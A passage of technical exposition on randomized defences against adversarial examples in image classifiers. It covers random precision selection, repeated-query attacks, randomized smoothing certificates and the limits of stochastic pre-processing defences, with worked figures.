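The game gives the attacker one try. If an image fools k of 13 equally likely widths and the device draws again for each prediction, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n tries is

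1 − (1 − k/13)^n.

| Widths fooled | One try | Ten tries | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 55% | 29 |
| 3 | 23% | 93% | 9 |
| 6 | 46% | 99.8% | 4 |

In the two-precision example, an even choice leaves accuracy at 45 + 10 · (1/2)^n percent after n tries, which is 50% after one try, 47.5% after two and 46.25% after three. The second try already makes the random choice worse than always using the first precision, because repeated tries eventually expose every weakness of every precision. A fixed precision gives the same answer each time, so resubmitting the same image does not help the attacker.

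Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the predicted class, not gradients or new optimization. They consider the threat realistic where queries are easy to make and carry little risk, and the reward for one success is high. That may be true for someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter, but not for an intruder whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm. A device could use a secret rule to give each exact image a fixed precision, but an attacker could get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly.

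Lucas and colleagues also asked whether randomness helps against a white-box attacker with one try. They replaced the random noise in three published defences with noise that stays the same for every prediction. Two of the defences kept almost the same robust accuracy. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns. Three alternating patterns matched the original. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step. But alternating patterns may also have interfered with the attack. If so, a device that alternates between two precisions could look more robust for the same reason.

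### Noise that comes with a proof

Randomized smoothing is a random defence with a mathematical guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with a base network f, and returns the most common class:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + n) = c ).

If the most common class has probability at least p_A and every other class has at most p_B, no alteration with an overall length below

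R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The proof works because altering the image only shifts the centre of the noise. Two bell curves with nearby centres overlap by a known amount, which limits how fast the probability of each class can change, however irregular the network is. The calculation doesn't depend on any attack, so a stronger attack can't overturn it. The guarantee is modest, though. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of about 1.5 brightness steps out of 255 in each value, compared with the usual budget of 8.

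A random choice among 13 precisions has no such radius. The draw doesn't depend on the image or blur it, so each width keeps its own sharp decision boundary. All 13 may classify an image correctly even though all their boundaries lie very close to it, and a tiny alteration can then reduce the chance of a correct answer from 1 to 0. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) shows that, in general, an attack can raise a random classifier's error rate only by a bounded amount if the distribution of the classifier's answers changes slowly with the input. Added noise can ensure that the distribution changes slowly, but choosing among fixed precisions doesn't.

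*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) adapts smoothing to quantized networks on devices that compute only with integers. It uses noise from a discrete Gaussian, which assigns each grid value h a probability proportional to exp(−h²/2σ²). Ordinary Gaussian noise needs floating-point arithmetic to generate, and rounding it changes its distribution in a way that is hard to account for in the proof. The certified radius keeps the same form, with the discrete Gaussian's cumulative distribution function in place of Φ, and applies to alterations that lie on the grid.

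Lin, Lou and colleagues report that their version of smoothing is about as accurate as floating-point smoothing and runs four to five times as fast on ordinary processors and mobile devices. But smoothing needs many predictions per image, often 100 or more, while random precision needs one. A device could use both, since the lemma behind the proof allows the base classifier to be random, but the guarantee would still come from the noise that smoothing adds.

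### The better the versions agree, the less the draw protects

Other defences apply a random transformation, such as a rotation or noise, to the image before the network reads it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) revisited five such defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging the gradient over 10 to 1,000 random draws per step. Attacks with a single draw per step also succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images, given suitable step sizes and, for two of the defences, many more steps. Many small steps average over the randomness even with one draw each. Choosing among 13 widths also adds little randomness, so a long ordinary attack that draws a new width at each step may be enough to average over it.

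Averaging helped when the randomness was larger. Against heavy Gaussian noise, an attack using 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded on 34.8% of images, while an attack using 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3%.

Gao and colleagues also found a trade-off that more randomness doesn't remove. To stay accurate, a network must learn to give the same answer under every random transformation. If it learns this perfectly, the transformation no longer affects the answer and can't protect the network. They prove the trade-off for a simple task, predicting a class y of −1 or +1 from one number x, which follows a normal distribution with mean y and a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds a random shift with a mean of 1. The table shows the values their formulas give when the shift has a standard deviation of 1 and the budget is 0.5.

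| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, adjusted classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, adjusted, many votes | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the shift seems to help until the classifier adapts to it. Robust accuracy as a share of all inputs never rises above the undefended classifier's 69.1%, because the defence loses more correct answers than it protects. Image classifiers showed the same trade-off. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a network on images transformed by BaRT, a defence that combines several random transformations, clean accuracy rose above 90% and attacks succeeded almost every time.

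In random precision training, all widths likewise learn to classify the same images correctly. If they also agree on every altered image, D is zero and the draw adds nothing. The draw helps only if the widths agree on clean images and fail on different alterations. The disagreements that DIVA finds are not enough, because another alteration within the budget may fool both versions. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for randomness that divides a task into independent parts, such as separate frequency bands in speech, where an attack on one part doesn't carry over to another. Rounding the same weights more or less coarsely doesn't divide the task in this way.
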